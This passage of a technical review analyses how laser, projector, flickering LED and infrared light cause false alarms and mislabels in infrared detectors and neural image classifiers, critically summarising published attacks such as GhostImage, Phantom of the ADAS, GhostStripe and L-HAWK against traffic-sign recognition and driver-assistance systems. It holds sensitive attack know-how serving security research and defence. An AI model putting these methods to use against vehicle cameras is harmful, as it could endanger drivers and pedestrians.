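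Pavlov and Rezunkov calculated these false alarms by putting the measured mean and standard deviation into a formula. Their evidence for the result is that gamma curves fit the histograms well, including at the brightest pixels. Counting the pixels above 0.012 V in the same recorded frames would have tested the calculation directly, but the paper reports no such count.

### Checking the arithmetic

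The published formula does not give the published numbers. It uses 2M as the shape parameter of the gamma distribution, which gives a rate of 0.0007 for the first row. Using M instead gives 0.0091, which matches the published 0.0094 given that the table lists the mean to only two digits. The other two HF rows and the last CO row also match with M.

A related problem is that the first entry in the bell-curve column, about 1.5 in a million, can be reproduced only by dividing the listed standard deviation by √2. The listed value puts the threshold 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a rate of 450 in a million.

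Both errors probably come from confusing two definitions of M. Fully depolarised light is the sum of two independent speckle patterns. If M describes each pattern, the total has shape parameter 2M and standard deviation U / √(2M). The M in the table is already the shape parameter of the total, so using it in formulas written for the other definition makes the interference seem to fluctuate less than it did. The two published rates in the first CO row also seem to be swapped, since the gamma distribution gives 0.81 there and the bell curve with the reduced standard deviation gives 0.887.

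The corrections don't change the gamma rates, but they do change how those rates compare with the bell curve's. In the first row as published, the bell curve underestimates false alarms 6,500-fold, but the true factor is about 20. In the second row it overestimates them, because the threshold is less than one standard deviation above the mean and the excess of bright grains appears only farther out. The bell curve is thus most misleading in weak interference, when the threshold still seems to leave ample margin. *Influence of laser interference on the detection capabilities* (Pavlov and Rezunkov, 2021) uses the bell-curve form for lasers outside the field of view, where the larger values of M make it a better approximation.

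### Raising the threshold

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold. Pavlov and Rezunkov calculated what it costs when the target's signal is 2.1 times the standard deviation of the interference:

| Threshold (V) | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 27.4% | 6.7% |
| 0.020 | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| 0.030 | 6.7% | 27.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.012 to 0.030 V exactly swaps the two error rates. The figures fit a bell curve with a mean of zero, as if the camera had already subtracted the average interference. They therefore reflect only the fluctuations. Including the average would cause more false alarms at every threshold.

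For the second row of the earlier table, the same calculation with the gamma distribution shows that bringing the false alarm rate back from 17% to 0.1% takes a threshold of about 0.036 V, three times the original and just below the target's 0.04 V. By Pavlov and Rezunkov's formula for misses, the camera would then miss about 23% of targets. That is probably too pessimistic for a target of this strength, because the formula lets interference lower the target's reading as often as it raises it. Stray laser light adds to the light from the target, so a target of 0.04 V should stay above the threshold.

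Raising the threshold makes the camera miss weaker targets. A target that gives 0.03 V is 15 times stronger than the electronic noise, and the quiet camera would detect it almost every time. At the new threshold, the camera detects it only when a grain adds at least 0.006 V to the same pixel, which happens about half the time.

In the third row, restoring the false-alarm rate takes a threshold of about 0.36 V, nine times the target's signal, and the camera would then report a pixel with a target hardly more often than one without. For a given M, the necessary threshold is proportional to the average interference, so it has to rise in proportion to the laser's power as long as the sensor responds linearly to light. A camera could limit false alarms by estimating U and M from each frame and adjusting its threshold, but it would still miss targets because they do not get brighter.

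### What carries over to a neural network

Neural networks now do much of this work. Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, count 558 papers on deep learning, about 64% of the methods they review. A network's threshold applies to a confidence score instead of a voltage, but the false-positive rate is still the area of the target-free distribution above the threshold. Raising the threshold still reduces false alarms but increases misses.

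The gamma distribution does not apply to a network's scores, because it describes light on the sensor and the network puts that light through many nonlinear steps. Doubling the laser power doubles the average interference but could raise, lower or hardly change the score of an empty patch. Nobody can predict the false alarm rate from U and M alone, so it has to be measured by running the network.

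Raising the threshold may also help less. Many networks convert a raw number into a score between 0 and 1, and very different large numbers get almost the same score. For example, 8 becomes 0.9997 and 12 becomes 0.99999. In *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of tiny infrared targets to push the raw numbers of targets and background clutter apart. Many false alarms with extremely high scores remained, so the team added a training penalty aimed at them. A threshold high enough to remove such false alarms would also remove many real targets. The images in this study contained ordinary clutter and no laser light.

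The Neyman–Pearson guarantee of the best possible detection also requires a score that ranks images in the same order as the likelihood ratio. A network trained on clean images may roughly do this for clean images. But if glare makes a ghost score higher than a real object, no threshold can accept the object and reject the ghost.

Designers can still control the false-positive rate without knowing how the network works. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) describes a method that sets thresholds using a labelled sample not used in training. With high probability, both error rates then stay below chosen limits, however inaccurate the network's score is. When targets and non-targets overlap too much for both limits to hold, the method leaves the doubtful cases undecided, and a person could check them. The guarantee still holds if targets become more or less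 common, which suits cameras that rarely see one. But it assumes that target-free images in service come from the same distribution as those in the sample, and a laser breaks that assumption. Adding dazzled images to the sample would help only as far as they resemble the dazzle the camera later encounters.

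## Projected light and laser beams against neural classifiers, 2018–2022

Machine-learning researchers had known since 2013 that small, calculated changes to an image's pixels can make a neural network mislabel it. To use this outside the laboratory, an attacker had to access the image file or put a sticker on the object. The researchers' interest in light had little to do with dazzle. Light can change what a camera records from a distance, and it leaves no trace once it is switched off.

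In the dazzle experiments of the 2000s, false matches were a by-product. In the experiments of 2018–2022, a computer usually searched for light that would cause an error, and in some the researchers chose in advance which wrong answer the classifier should give. Most of these experiments lit an object or showed a picture on a wall or screen without dazzling the camera, which recorded the result accurately.

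### Why a corrupted picture gets a confident label

Softmax scores always add up to 100%, so one class can gain only what the others lose. The ratio between two classes' scores is e raised to the difference between their raw outputs (logits). A difference of 2 gives a ratio of about 7.4, and a difference of 3 gives about 20. Small shifts in the logits can therefore move most of the score from one class to another.

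Suppose a classifier knows three road signs and looks at a STOP sign:

| Picture | | STOP | YIELD | MERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Raw number | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| | Score | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| With a streak that resembles part of a YIELD sign | Raw number | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| | Score | 26.3% | 71.5% | 2.2% |
| With the STOP sign washed out | Raw number | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | Score | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |

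In the second picture, the streak has moved two raw numbers by 1.5 each, and the classifier now reports YIELD with a score of 71.5%. In the third, the light has added nothing that looks like a YIELD sign, and YIELD's raw number is still 3. Its score rises from 11.7% to 66.5% only because the evidence for STOP has weakened. A classifier can therefore report a confident false positive even when the light adds no false feature to the picture.

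If the classifier had a fourth class for "none of these", with a constant raw score of 4, it would still label the clean picture STOP, at 66%, but it would label the washed-out one "none of these", at 64%. The classifiers in the experiments below had no such class. A short list of unrelated classes also makes the errors look stranger, because a network limited to ten classes may have none closer to a badly lit frog than "airplane".

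### Light on the object

In *Projecting Trouble* (2018), Nichols and Jasper aimed an office projector at a printed photograph of a horse and recorded the scene with a webcam. Their classifier was a ResNet38 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The projector showed one small coloured square. A search program tried many colours and positions, then varied the ones that most reduced the score for "horse". The score fell from 98% to 22%, but "horse" may still have been the top label, because the other nine classes shared the remaining 78%, an average of less than 9% each.

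The error was clearer with a toy car. Without the projector, the scores were 89% for automobile and 11% for truck. With the projector, they were 43% for automobile and 57% for truck. In raw scores, automobile's lead of 2.1 became a lead of 0.3 for truck.

Nichols and Jasper then repeated the test with a toy for each of the ten classes and added two controls: plain white light from the projector, and white light with a square of random colour and position. The toys for automobile, bird, horse and ship kept a score of practically 100% throughout. The other six did not:

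| Toy | Room light | White light | White light, random square | White light, searched square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Cat | 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Frog | 89% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Deer | 100% | 52% | 55% | 47% |
| Dog | 99% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| Truck | 100% | 83% | 82% | 83% |

These are average scores for the true class. The search did noticeably better than white light only for the dog. The last column understates the best squares because it averages all 200 pictures from the search, including those of squares that worked poorly. Even so, plain white light lowered the cat's and the frog's scores to 1%. Ordinary lamps and headlights could do the same without any attacker.

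The result is also fragile because the scores varied widely with the toy's distance and orientation even with no added light. The experimenters therefore moved each toy to the position with the highest score before recording. Squares that fell on the background could also change the label. Nichols and Jasper report only the true class's score in these trials, so the wrong labels are unknown.

Two Chinese-led teams replaced the projector with lasers. In *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021), Duan, Mao and colleagues modelled the beam as a coloured line across the picture, defined by its wavelength, position, angle, width and brightness. Their program changed these values at random and kept each change that lowered the score of the correct class. This was a black-box attack, meaning that it used the network's scores but not its internal workings. They tested it on a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet,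 a collection with 1,000 classes. With a simulated beam added, the network mislabelled 95.1% of 1,000 photographs that it had previously classified correctly.

In tests with real low-power lasers and a phone camera, the attack fooled the network every time indoors, on a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign in front of a black background. Outdoors, it succeeded 77.43% of the time on a stop sign. Both tests counted any wrong label as a success.

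The search accounts for only part of the 95.1% success rate. Duan's team also added a fixed simulated beam to 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, without any search, and got success rates from 34% for violet to 59% for yellow. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the same network mislabels about 22% of ImageNet photographs with no beam on them, and the team does not say that it removed the mislabeled ones first. If it did not, the beam added 12 to 37 percentage points.

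Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, used groups of small round spots instead of a line and chose their positions with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates of each round. In simulation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, green spots fooled ResNet50 in 87.7% of cases, red in 82.6% and blue in 78.7%. About 15 spots were enough for a success rate of roughly 50%. The team concludes that blue works best, although green did better in its main test.

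Outdoors, ten green spots on a stop sign in daylight gave these results:

| Camera angle | Success rate | Photographs fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80.56% | 29 of 36 |
| 30° | 77.78% | 28 of 36 |
| 45° | 41.67% | 15 of 36 |

The counts follow from the rates and the total of 108 photographs. Hu and colleagues present their spots as more robust than Duan's beam because the spots' rate was 80.56% and the beam's was 77.4%. With 36 photographs, that difference is about one picture, and the 95% confidence interval for 29 out of 36 runs from 65% to 90%. The interval would be wider if the photographs of the one sign were not independent of each other. The drop at 45° is much larger than the difference between the spots and the beam, and is probably real. Indoors, all 25 photographs fooled the network.

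In all three studies, the light changed the label of a real object.

### The wrong labels resemble the light

Duan's team found two patterns in the wrong labels. Sometimes the beam's features combined with the object's. A king snake under a yellow beam was classified as corn, whose rows of kernels look a little like the snake's scales, and a hedgehog under a violet beam as a cardoon, a thistle-like plant. A loggerhead turtle in blue light was classified as a jellyfish, and a radio in red light as a space heater. In other cases the label came from the beam itself, such as cotton swab, volcano or bubble. A beam in the corner of the picture could be enough to change the label.

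The team also counted how often each label appeared with and without beams. These are the labels that gained most in each range of wavelengths:

| Wavelength (nm) | Label | Share of pictures, no beam | Share of pictures, beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380–470 | Feather boa | 0.10% | 2.20% |
| 470–560 | Tennis ball | 0.10% | 2.46% |
| 560–650 | Rapeseed | 0.13% | 1.94% |
| 650–740 | Volcano | 0.11% | 2.14% |

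This is one of the few results in this literature that comes close to a false-positive rate. ImageNet's classes are about equally common in its test pictures, so about 0.1% of the pictures show a tennis ball. With a green beam, the network labels 2.46% of the pictures as tennis balls. Even if it labels every real tennis ball correctly, at least 2.36% of the pictures are false positives, and at most 4% of its tennis ball labels are correct. The share of pictures with "spotlight" among the five highest-scoring labels rose from 0.64% to 7.98%, and the share with "candle" rose from 0.19% to 6.21%.

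Spots produce different labels than lines do. In Hu's simulations, the most common wrong label was "hair slide", and ImageNet's training pictures of hair slides often show shiny plastic crystals. Other wrong labels were joystick, bubble, envelope and Petri dish, and a quail was labeled a peacock. With real spots, the labels were park bench and lawn mower outdoors, and modem and croquet ball indoors. Some of these resemble spots less clearly, and the object's surroundings may have contributed.

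Designers could use these patterns to detect hostile light. If a camera system suddenly reports candles, spotlights and volcanoes on a street where it never did before, someone has probably pointed a light at the scene. A system that can only output road-sign labels would not give this warning, because it has to label the same light as a sign.

### Choosing the answer

Making a classifier give a particular wrong label is harder than making it give any wrong label. Among the early studies of projected light, the GhostImage experiments of Man and colleagues measured this difference most thoroughly. They shone a projector into the camera lens, and the attack pattern appeared in a lens ghost while automatic exposure darkened the rest of the scene. Their first attacker knows the type of camera but not the classifier, and projects a small picture of the sign it wants the classifier to report.

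The main test used an automotive camera and a classifier for eight American traffic signs, at five distances. The background was a blackboard for creation attacks and a printed sign of another class for alteration attacks. In the digital version, the team added the small picture to the image file without using a projector or lens.

| Distance | Creation, digital | Creation, real camera | Alteration, digital | Alteration, real camera |
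|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

The rates fall with distance because the projector's beam spreads, so fewer of its pixels fit into the ghost. The team used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels at 1 m but only 2 by 2 at 5 m, which is too few to show a recognisable sign. The lens and projector also distort colours and blur the picture, which explains most of the gap between the digital and real columns.

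With eight classes, a classifier that gave every ghost the same label would match the chosen sign 12.5% of the time. The creation rates at 4 and 5 m are about that level, so the attacker no longer had real control over the label at those distances.

However, the false positives continued when the attacker lost control of the label. The classifier had to assign one of its eight signs to any ghost, so at a creation rate of 10% it gave the intended sign in 10% of the trials and another sign in the other 90%. A complete system would report a sign only if the detector that runs before the classifier selected the ghost. Man and colleagues assumed that it would, based on the STOP sign that YOLOv3 reported.

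Their second attacker also knows the classifier's structure and parameters (a white-box attack). This attacker uses a program to calculate a pattern instead of shrinking a picture of a sign. The pattern is meant to raise the chosen class's raw number above all the others, deliberately causing the shift in the worked example above. At each step, the program models how the projector, lens and automatic exposure will change the pattern. The pattern can only add light, because a projector cannot darken a surface.

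The calculated patterns did much better. In emulation, creation succeeded in 100% of cases at every distance. With the real automotive camera, it succeeded in 100% of cases at 1 m and slightly fewer at longer distances. Some patterns looked roughly like the sign, such as two vertical bars for "added lane". Most had a blue tint because this camera's ghosts were bluish. Alteration was harder because the real sign was still in the picture. In emulation with patterns of 8 by 8 pixels, it succeeded in 75% of cases, and most pairs of signs either always worked or never did. Turning another sign into SCHOOL was hardest, probably because that sign is green while the others are red or yellow.

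Man and colleagues also found, in emulation on an ImageNet network, that causing any wrong label took a much simpler pattern than causing a chosen one. To get a particular label out of 1,000, they needed a pattern of at least 15 by 15 pixels, and the success rate dropped sharply at 10 by 10 or below. A pattern of 3 by 3 pixels was always enough to cause some wrong label, and a single block of colour did so in half of the cases. An ordinary lamp also leaves a single block of colour in a ghost, but the rate for a random lamp would be lower because the program had chosen the colour in these tests.

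Results changed with the camera and with the daylight. A second camera with a simpler lens and no working automatic exposure gave creation rates of 75%, 46%, 34% and 12.5% at 1 to 4 m, and the last is exactly the level of chance. The team had not adjusted its model to this camera. It then mounted the automotive camera on the hood of a car in front of a real STOP sign, with the projector about 4 m away:

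| Time | Ambient light (lux) | Alteration success |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 | 51% |
| Night, headlights on | 30 | 43% |

The noon result follows from the dimming formula. The laboratory had about 300 lux of ambient light, whereas the noon sun was so much brighter than the projector that the ghost hardly changed the image. At dusk and at night, the attacks that turned STOP into YIELD, "added lane" or "pedestrian crossing" succeeded every time, so the overall rates average over large differences between target signs.

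The last camera was an indoor security camera pointed at photographs on a monitor. ImageNet has no class for "person", so the team used six pictures of things people wear, such as sunglasses, a sarong and a sweatshirt. Every calculated pattern changed the label. The new labels included geyser, jellyfish, candle, table lamp and plastic bag, which are mostly pale or glowing, much as in Duan's results. An alarm set to respond to people would not have gone off, so these errors were misses.

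### Projected people and signs

In 2020, *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, showed that an attacker can make a network detect a nonexistent object without searching for an effective pattern or knowing how the network works. The team showed pictures to advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the software that brakes, steers or warns the driver. It defined a phantom as a visual object without depth, projected on a surface or shown on a screen, that the system treats as real.

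The team drove a Tesla Model X at 18 miles per hour towards a projected image of a pedestrian on a closed road. The car reported a person and braked to 14 miles per hour. In a second test, the team used a television screen as a digital billboard and played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared briefly in one corner. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, a warning device that owners can add to ordinary cars, also issued false notifications about projected and displayed road signs.

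The camera in this case accurately recorded an image of a pedestrian that really was on the road, and no light entered the lens at harmful strength. Nassi and colleagues explain that a detector learns the outlines, edges and colours of objects from photographs of real ones. It has not been trained on projections labelled as unreal, so a good picture of a person matches everything it has learned about people. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid body because none was there. The team suspects a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car brakes for whatever any one sensor reports. Such a policy reduces misses but increases false positives, much as a lower detection threshold does.

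The Tesla detected every phantom stop sign projected in front of it for longer than about 0.42 seconds, and fewer of those shown for less time. Security Affairs' *Fooling self-driving cars by displaying virtual objects* gives 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device. Both figures are display times, although the article describes them as the time in which the vehicles stopped. The team's own accounts of the billboard test differ, with 0.125 seconds in one and 0.5 seconds in another. The longer figure fits the Tesla measurements better. A filter that waits for a few consistent frames would not remove a phantom that stays for half a second, which is about 15 frames at 30 frames a second.

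A follow-up, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), found that the device rejected projected signs with the wrong shape but accepted signs with the wrong colours. The device also reported a sign that a drone had projected on a building. The shape requirement is mildly reassuring about accidental light, because a coloured reflection would need the outline of a sign to cause a false notification.

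These tests show that the errors happen and that a car acts on them, but demonstrations on a closed road can't show how often this happens in ordinary driving. Their advantage over the classifier experiments is that they used complete commercial products, including any filters and cross-checks the makers had built in.

### A committee to reject phantoms

Nassi's team proposed GhostBusters, a defence that uses only the camera image to check each object the detector reports. Four small neural networks separately examine the object's reflected light, context, surface and depth. A stop sign in the middle of the sky fails the context check, and a pedestrian with the texture of asphalt fails the surface check. A further step combines the four results, so the defence does not depend on a single clue that an attacker could imitate.

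In the team's tests, the committee had a true-positive rate of 0.994 at a false-positive rate of zero. A "positive" here is presumably an object that the committee calls a phantom, so it caught 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real object. A false positive would be a real stop sign that the car ignores, which is worse than most phantoms. Even if the committee rejected none of 1,000 real signs in a test, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% confidence bound of 3 divided by the number of cases.

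The team also put the committee behind seven road-sign detectors, which phantoms had fooled in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases. With the committee, the rate fell to 0.01%. But if 0.6% of phantoms get past the committee, the combined rate should be about 0.5% or 0.6%. The two figures may come from different threshold settings, in which case the setting that gave 0.01% probably also rejected some real signs.

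Duan's team tried a simpler defence against its laser beams, retraining ResNet50 on pictures half of which had a random simulated beam added. The attack's success rate fell from 95.1% to 77.2%, and its search took three times as many attempts. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, from 78.19% to 78.40%. The gain in robustness is modest, and the training and the attack used simulated beams of the same form, which probably favours the defence.

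### Networks of 2012 to 2018

The classifiers in these studies were already old when the researchers attacked them. In a 2022 paper, Hu's team tested the pictures that had fooled ResNet50 on seven other networks, the newest from 2018. In simulation, AlexNet from 2012 mislabelled 96% to 97% of them. Inception v3 from 2016 mislabelled between 32% and 65%, depending on the colour of the spots, and MobileNet from 2018 between 88% and 96%. Newer networks were therefore not always more resistant. AlexNet is the least accurate of the seven on clean photographs, so it would have made some of its errors without any spots.

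Results on the outdoor pictures varied even more between networks. Of the 29 head-on stop-sign photographs that had fooled ResNet50, Inception v3 mislabelled 3 and VGG19 mislabelled 6, while ResNet101, DenseNet and AlexNet mislabelled all 29. Error rates on the same pictures can thus differ about tenfold from one network to another.

The success rates in the five studies describe networks designed between 2012 and 2018, and the Tesla and Mobileye results apply to the products of 2020. Newer networks learn from far more pictures and may handle odd lighting better, but any that must still choose from a fixed list without a "none of these" option has the weakness shown in the worked example. Measuring how often a current system makes such errors would require repeating the experiments on it, using the same scenes with and without the added light.

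## Pulsed and invisible light against neural classifiers, 2021–2026

People nearby can see light from a projector or a steady laser beam. From 2021, researchers turned to light that people do not notice because it either flickers too fast for the eye or is infrared. Several teams report that attacks with such light also work on moving vehicles.

### How a flickering light becomes stripes

Most cameras in cars, phones and laptops have a rolling shutter. The sensor exposes every row of the image for the same length of time, but each row starts slightly later than the one above it. The delay is the time the sensor needs to read out one row. Because the exposures overlap, a block of neighbouring rows is collecting light at any instant, and its height is:

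rows affected = exposure time / row reading time

In a rolling-shutter camera, a very short flash brightens only the rows being exposed at that moment, which form a horizontal band. In *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, Stein and Stern (2023) found a band of 37 rows on a laptop webcam. This corresponds to an exposure of about 1.1 ms, given the row reading time of about 30 µs that they describe as typical. Several flashes in one frame produce several bands, and coloured light produces coloured bands.

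Long exposures blur the stripes. With the same reading time, each flash covers a band of 33 rows at an exposure of 1/1000 s and 133 rows at 1/250 s. If a traffic sign is only 60 rows tall in the picture, the longer exposure can spread each flash over the whole sign and tint it evenly. The stripes also drift up or down from frame to frame unless the light repeats its pattern at exactly the camera's frame rate.

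The eye averages light over a much longer time than one row's exposure. Above roughly 50 to 90 flashes a second, it sees a steady glow whose brightness is the lamp's full brightness multiplied by the share of time it is on. A lamp that is on 1% of the time looks a hundred times dimmer than the same lamp left on, but it still delivers its full brightness to the rows exposed during a flash.

A dim glow can still be visible, so Stein and Stern used a model of how light scatters inside the eye to calculate when a person would notice it. With their shortest flashes, the laser would go unnoticed only by people more than 5° from the camera's line of sight. Longer flashes fooled the network more often, but people up to 15° from that line would notice the laser. Stein and Stern report no test with human observers.

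### One mug in a dark room

Stein and Stern placed a small laser beside a coffee mug and shone it at the webcam in a dark room. A program had calculated a pattern of flashes meant to make ResNet50, which Duan's and Hu's teams had also attacked, mislabel the mug. The laser was not synchronised with the camera, so the flashes appeared as stripes at a different height in each picture. The program allowed for this by averaging over all possible starting times. ResNet50 mislabelled the mug in 85% of 254 trials.

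With 254 trials, chance alone would move this figure by only about four percentage points either way. But Stein and Stern used the same mug in every trial and tested no other object with a real camera, so we can't infer from this figure how the network would do on other objects. In simulations with various objects, the average success rate was 90%, and how well the weakest patterns worked depended on the size of the object in the picture.

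They chose a dark room to give the classifier ideal conditions when the laser was off. Darkness probably helped the laser too, because there was no other light in the scene. In daylight the camera would also shorten its exposure, and by the formula above a tenfold cut would shrink each band from 37 rows to about four. The paper gives no error rate for the same mug with the laser off, so we don't know how many of the errors the laser caused.

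The experiment showed that, in the dark, brief flashes made one network, ResNet50, misname one mug seen through one webcam most of the time. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that the method deceives the network while keeping the light "completely invisible". Stein and Stern did not test vehicles or traffic signs, or aim for any particular wrong label. ResNet50 had to choose one of its 1,000 labels for every picture, so each of the roughly 216 errors was also a false report of some other object.

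### Stripes that stay in place

Traffic-light recognition software sorts lights into only a few colours, so a single coloured stripe in the image can be enough to change the result. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, shone a laser into the camera so that a stripe covered the traffic light, which made the software read red as green, or green as red. They report that this worked over consecutive frames, from more than 40 m away, against a moving vehicle. The attacker wants a specific false class, since a false green can send a car through a junction and a false red can make it brake suddenly.

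Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, describe tracking a moving car as a major practical difficulty for attacks that aim a laser at the camera lens. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this problem by lighting the sign instead. Their system, GhostStripe, uses flickering LEDs that look like ordinary lighting to a passer-by but leave coloured stripes on the sign in the camera's image. The car's detector still found the sign accurately, so the errors came from the classifier that labels it.

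Guo's team wanted the wrong label to stay the same from frame to frame, because software can treat a label that keeps changing as a fault. They tested four kinds of stripes on a stop sign outdoors, on partly cloudy days, with the camera in a car moving at about 10 km/h:

| Stripes | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Calculated, but drifting | 54.5% | 22.4% |
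| Calculated and held still | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Calculated and placed exactly | At least 89.5% | 83.2% |

The last two rows show GhostStripe's two versions when the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. Without that knowledge, the rates were 73.4% for any wrong label in the third row and 82.4% for the chosen label in the fourth. The third-row version needs no access to the car, but the attacker cannot control where the stripes land on the sign and so cannot choose the label. The fourth-row version made the classifier label the stop sign "priority road", which means nearly the opposite. It requires a sensor attached to the victim's car, and the team suggests that a dishonest garage could install one.

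The paper's headline figures of 94% and 97% come from the best runs of the two versions. The averages for the same measure are about 50% and 83%.

The first row matters most for accidental false positives. Many ordinary LED lamps flicker and can leave stripes in a camera's image, but the random stripes in this test hardly ever changed the label. This is reassuring, though the test used only one sign and one classifier.

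The yield sign was harder to change than some others, probably because no other sign has its upside-down triangle. In a stationary test where the attacker had no knowledge of the classifier, the version that needs no access to the car never changed the yield sign's label, and the targeted version changed it to "priority road" in only 10% of frames. The targeted version also failed completely at an exposure of 1/250 s, as the formula for the band's height would suggest, but worked well at 1/750 s or shorter. Guo's team argues that car cameras need short exposures anyway to avoid motion blur.

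### Why some cameras see infrared

Silicon sensors respond to wavelengths up to about 1,000 nm, whereas the eye sees almost nothing beyond 760 to 780 nm. Most cameras have a filter that blocks the infrared in between, because it would spoil the colours. Some car cameras omit the filter to see better at night. Sato and colleagues write that manufacturers seldom say which cameras lack it, and cite earlier research for the claim that the Tesla Model 3 has no such filter.

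In a camera without an infrared-blocking filter, near-infrared light leaks through the red, green and blue filters over the pixels and appears in the picture as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange. A driver looking at a sign lit this way sees nothing unusual. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim et al., 2026) tested the same type of sensor with and without the infrared-blocking filter. Both classifiers misread every image of an attacked sign without the filter and read every image correctly with it.

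Sato's team shone an infrared laser from the roadside onto a sign, using a program to choose where the spot should fall. They counted a success whenever the software mislabeled the sign or failed to find it. Indoors, the success rate was 100% for 15 of the 16 combinations of camera, sign and classifier, and 90% for the other. Spots in random places changed the stop sign's label in 0% or 20% of cases, depending on the classifier, and the speed-limit sign's label in 10% or 64%. Speed-limit signs are probably more vulnerable because the infrared spot stands out more against white than against red.

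In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier give a specific wrong label. They shone infrared light through a printed film to project a pattern of light and shadow onto a traffic sign. A pattern can vary in many more ways than a round spot, so the search program has more chances to find one that produces the chosen label. Indoors, all ten patterns succeeded in each of three tasks, which were lowering a speed limit, raising one and turning a stop sign into a speed limit. In a parking lot, nine, eight and ten of the ten succeeded, respectively. The classifier still labeled the sign correctly under the infrared lamp without a pattern, so the errors came from the pattern.

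Kühr's team spun a bar of infrared LEDs in front of a traffic sign to draw a bright disc or parts of one. With the bar spinning but the LEDs off, the two main classifiers read almost every image correctly. With the LEDs on, ResNet50 misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 m. ConvNeXt small, a newer network, misread it in 41% to 100% of frames. Both networks misread a 30 km/h sign at 5 m in only 2% to 17% of frames.

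The wrong labels were far from random, though the researchers did not choose them. In 13 of the 16 stop-sign tests, the most common wrong label was "No Vehicles". In Germany, that sign is a white disc with a red border, so a red stop sign with a bright disc over its lettering may look similar. In the team's simulation, the most common wrong label for ResNet50 had instead been "Road Work".

### Objects that appear only under the laser

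The experiments on signs changed the label of a real object, but in *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also made detectors report objects that were not there. They combined a printed picture with a laser aimed at the camera. Without the laser, detectors mostly ignore the picture or read it as harmless. When the laser puts a coloured stripe across the picture, they report something else, such as a stop sign. The laser light is visible, so the attack relies on distance and a small device to escape notice.

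The tests covered three tasks, three object detectors and four stationary cameras. Hiding an object succeeded in 99.8% of cases on average, creating one in 88.4%, and changing an object's label in 90.3%. These averages include tests with the laser off, where success means that the picture did no harm. With the laser on, the averages were 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%. YOLOv3 with one phone camera reported the false object in only 23% of frames, even in the best half of the video.

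The same problem affects the paper's headline figure of 91.9% at 50 m, measured from a car moving at 5 km/h. The figure averages the results for hiding and creating over the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300, which is less than two seconds of a ten-second video. Creating alone reached 83.3% over the best 50 frames but 44% over the best 150, while hiding stayed at 98%.

Creating a false object also depended on knowing which detector was in use. Pictures designed for either of the two YOLO detectors never made Faster R-CNN report the false object in the moving test. Pictures designed for Faster R-CNN made the YOLO detectors report it in 20% and 26% of the best 50 frames.

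In simulation, green stripes were better at hiding a stop sign, and red stripes were better at creating a false one. This fits the earlier laser results, in which the wrong labels often named objects that looked like the light.

### A specific false class, or only a lost one

| Study | Could the researchers choose the false class? | What the software reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and Stern | No | Various wrong labels in 85% of trials |
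| Yan and colleagues | Yes, red or green | The wrong traffic-light colour |
| Guo and colleagues, no access to the car | No | One main wrong sign in about 50% of frames |
| Guo and colleagues, sensor on the car | Yes | The chosen sign in 83% of frames |
| Sato and colleagues | No | A wrong sign from classifiers, usually no sign from detectors |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | The false object in 79% of cases, the changed label in 84% |
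| Zimmer and colleagues | Yes | The chosen sign in 85% to 99% of frames |
| Kühr and colleagues | No | Mostly "No Vehicles" |

These rates come from different measures and conditions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The attacks by Stein and Stern, Sato's team and Kühr's team mainly made the software lose the true class, and the classifiers then gave a false one because they always output a label. When Sato's team attacked detectors, a successful attack usually just stopped the detector from finding the sign. A system that relies on a single detector would then miss the sign without producing a false positive, whereas a system that sends every sign it finds to a classifier would have both errors.

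An attacker who does not choose the wrong label may still be able to predict it. In driving tests by Sato's team, the wrong label for the real sign matched the one in their simulation anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. At night, one classifier misread the speed-limit sign in every frame at all three speeds, but never as the label the simulation had predicted.

Hiding objects was also easier on average than creating false ones in every physical test of L-HAWK that compared the two. This is plausible because a stripe can hide an object by damaging any of the features the detector relies on, but a false object needs enough of those features to pass the threshold. Bright light aimed at a detector should therefore cause misses more readily than false positives, unless someone designed it to do otherwise.

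### What "moving vehicle" means

Liu's team tested the widest range of speeds. These are the shares of all usable frames in which each attack worked, as the car drove from 15 m to 1 m away from the printed picture:

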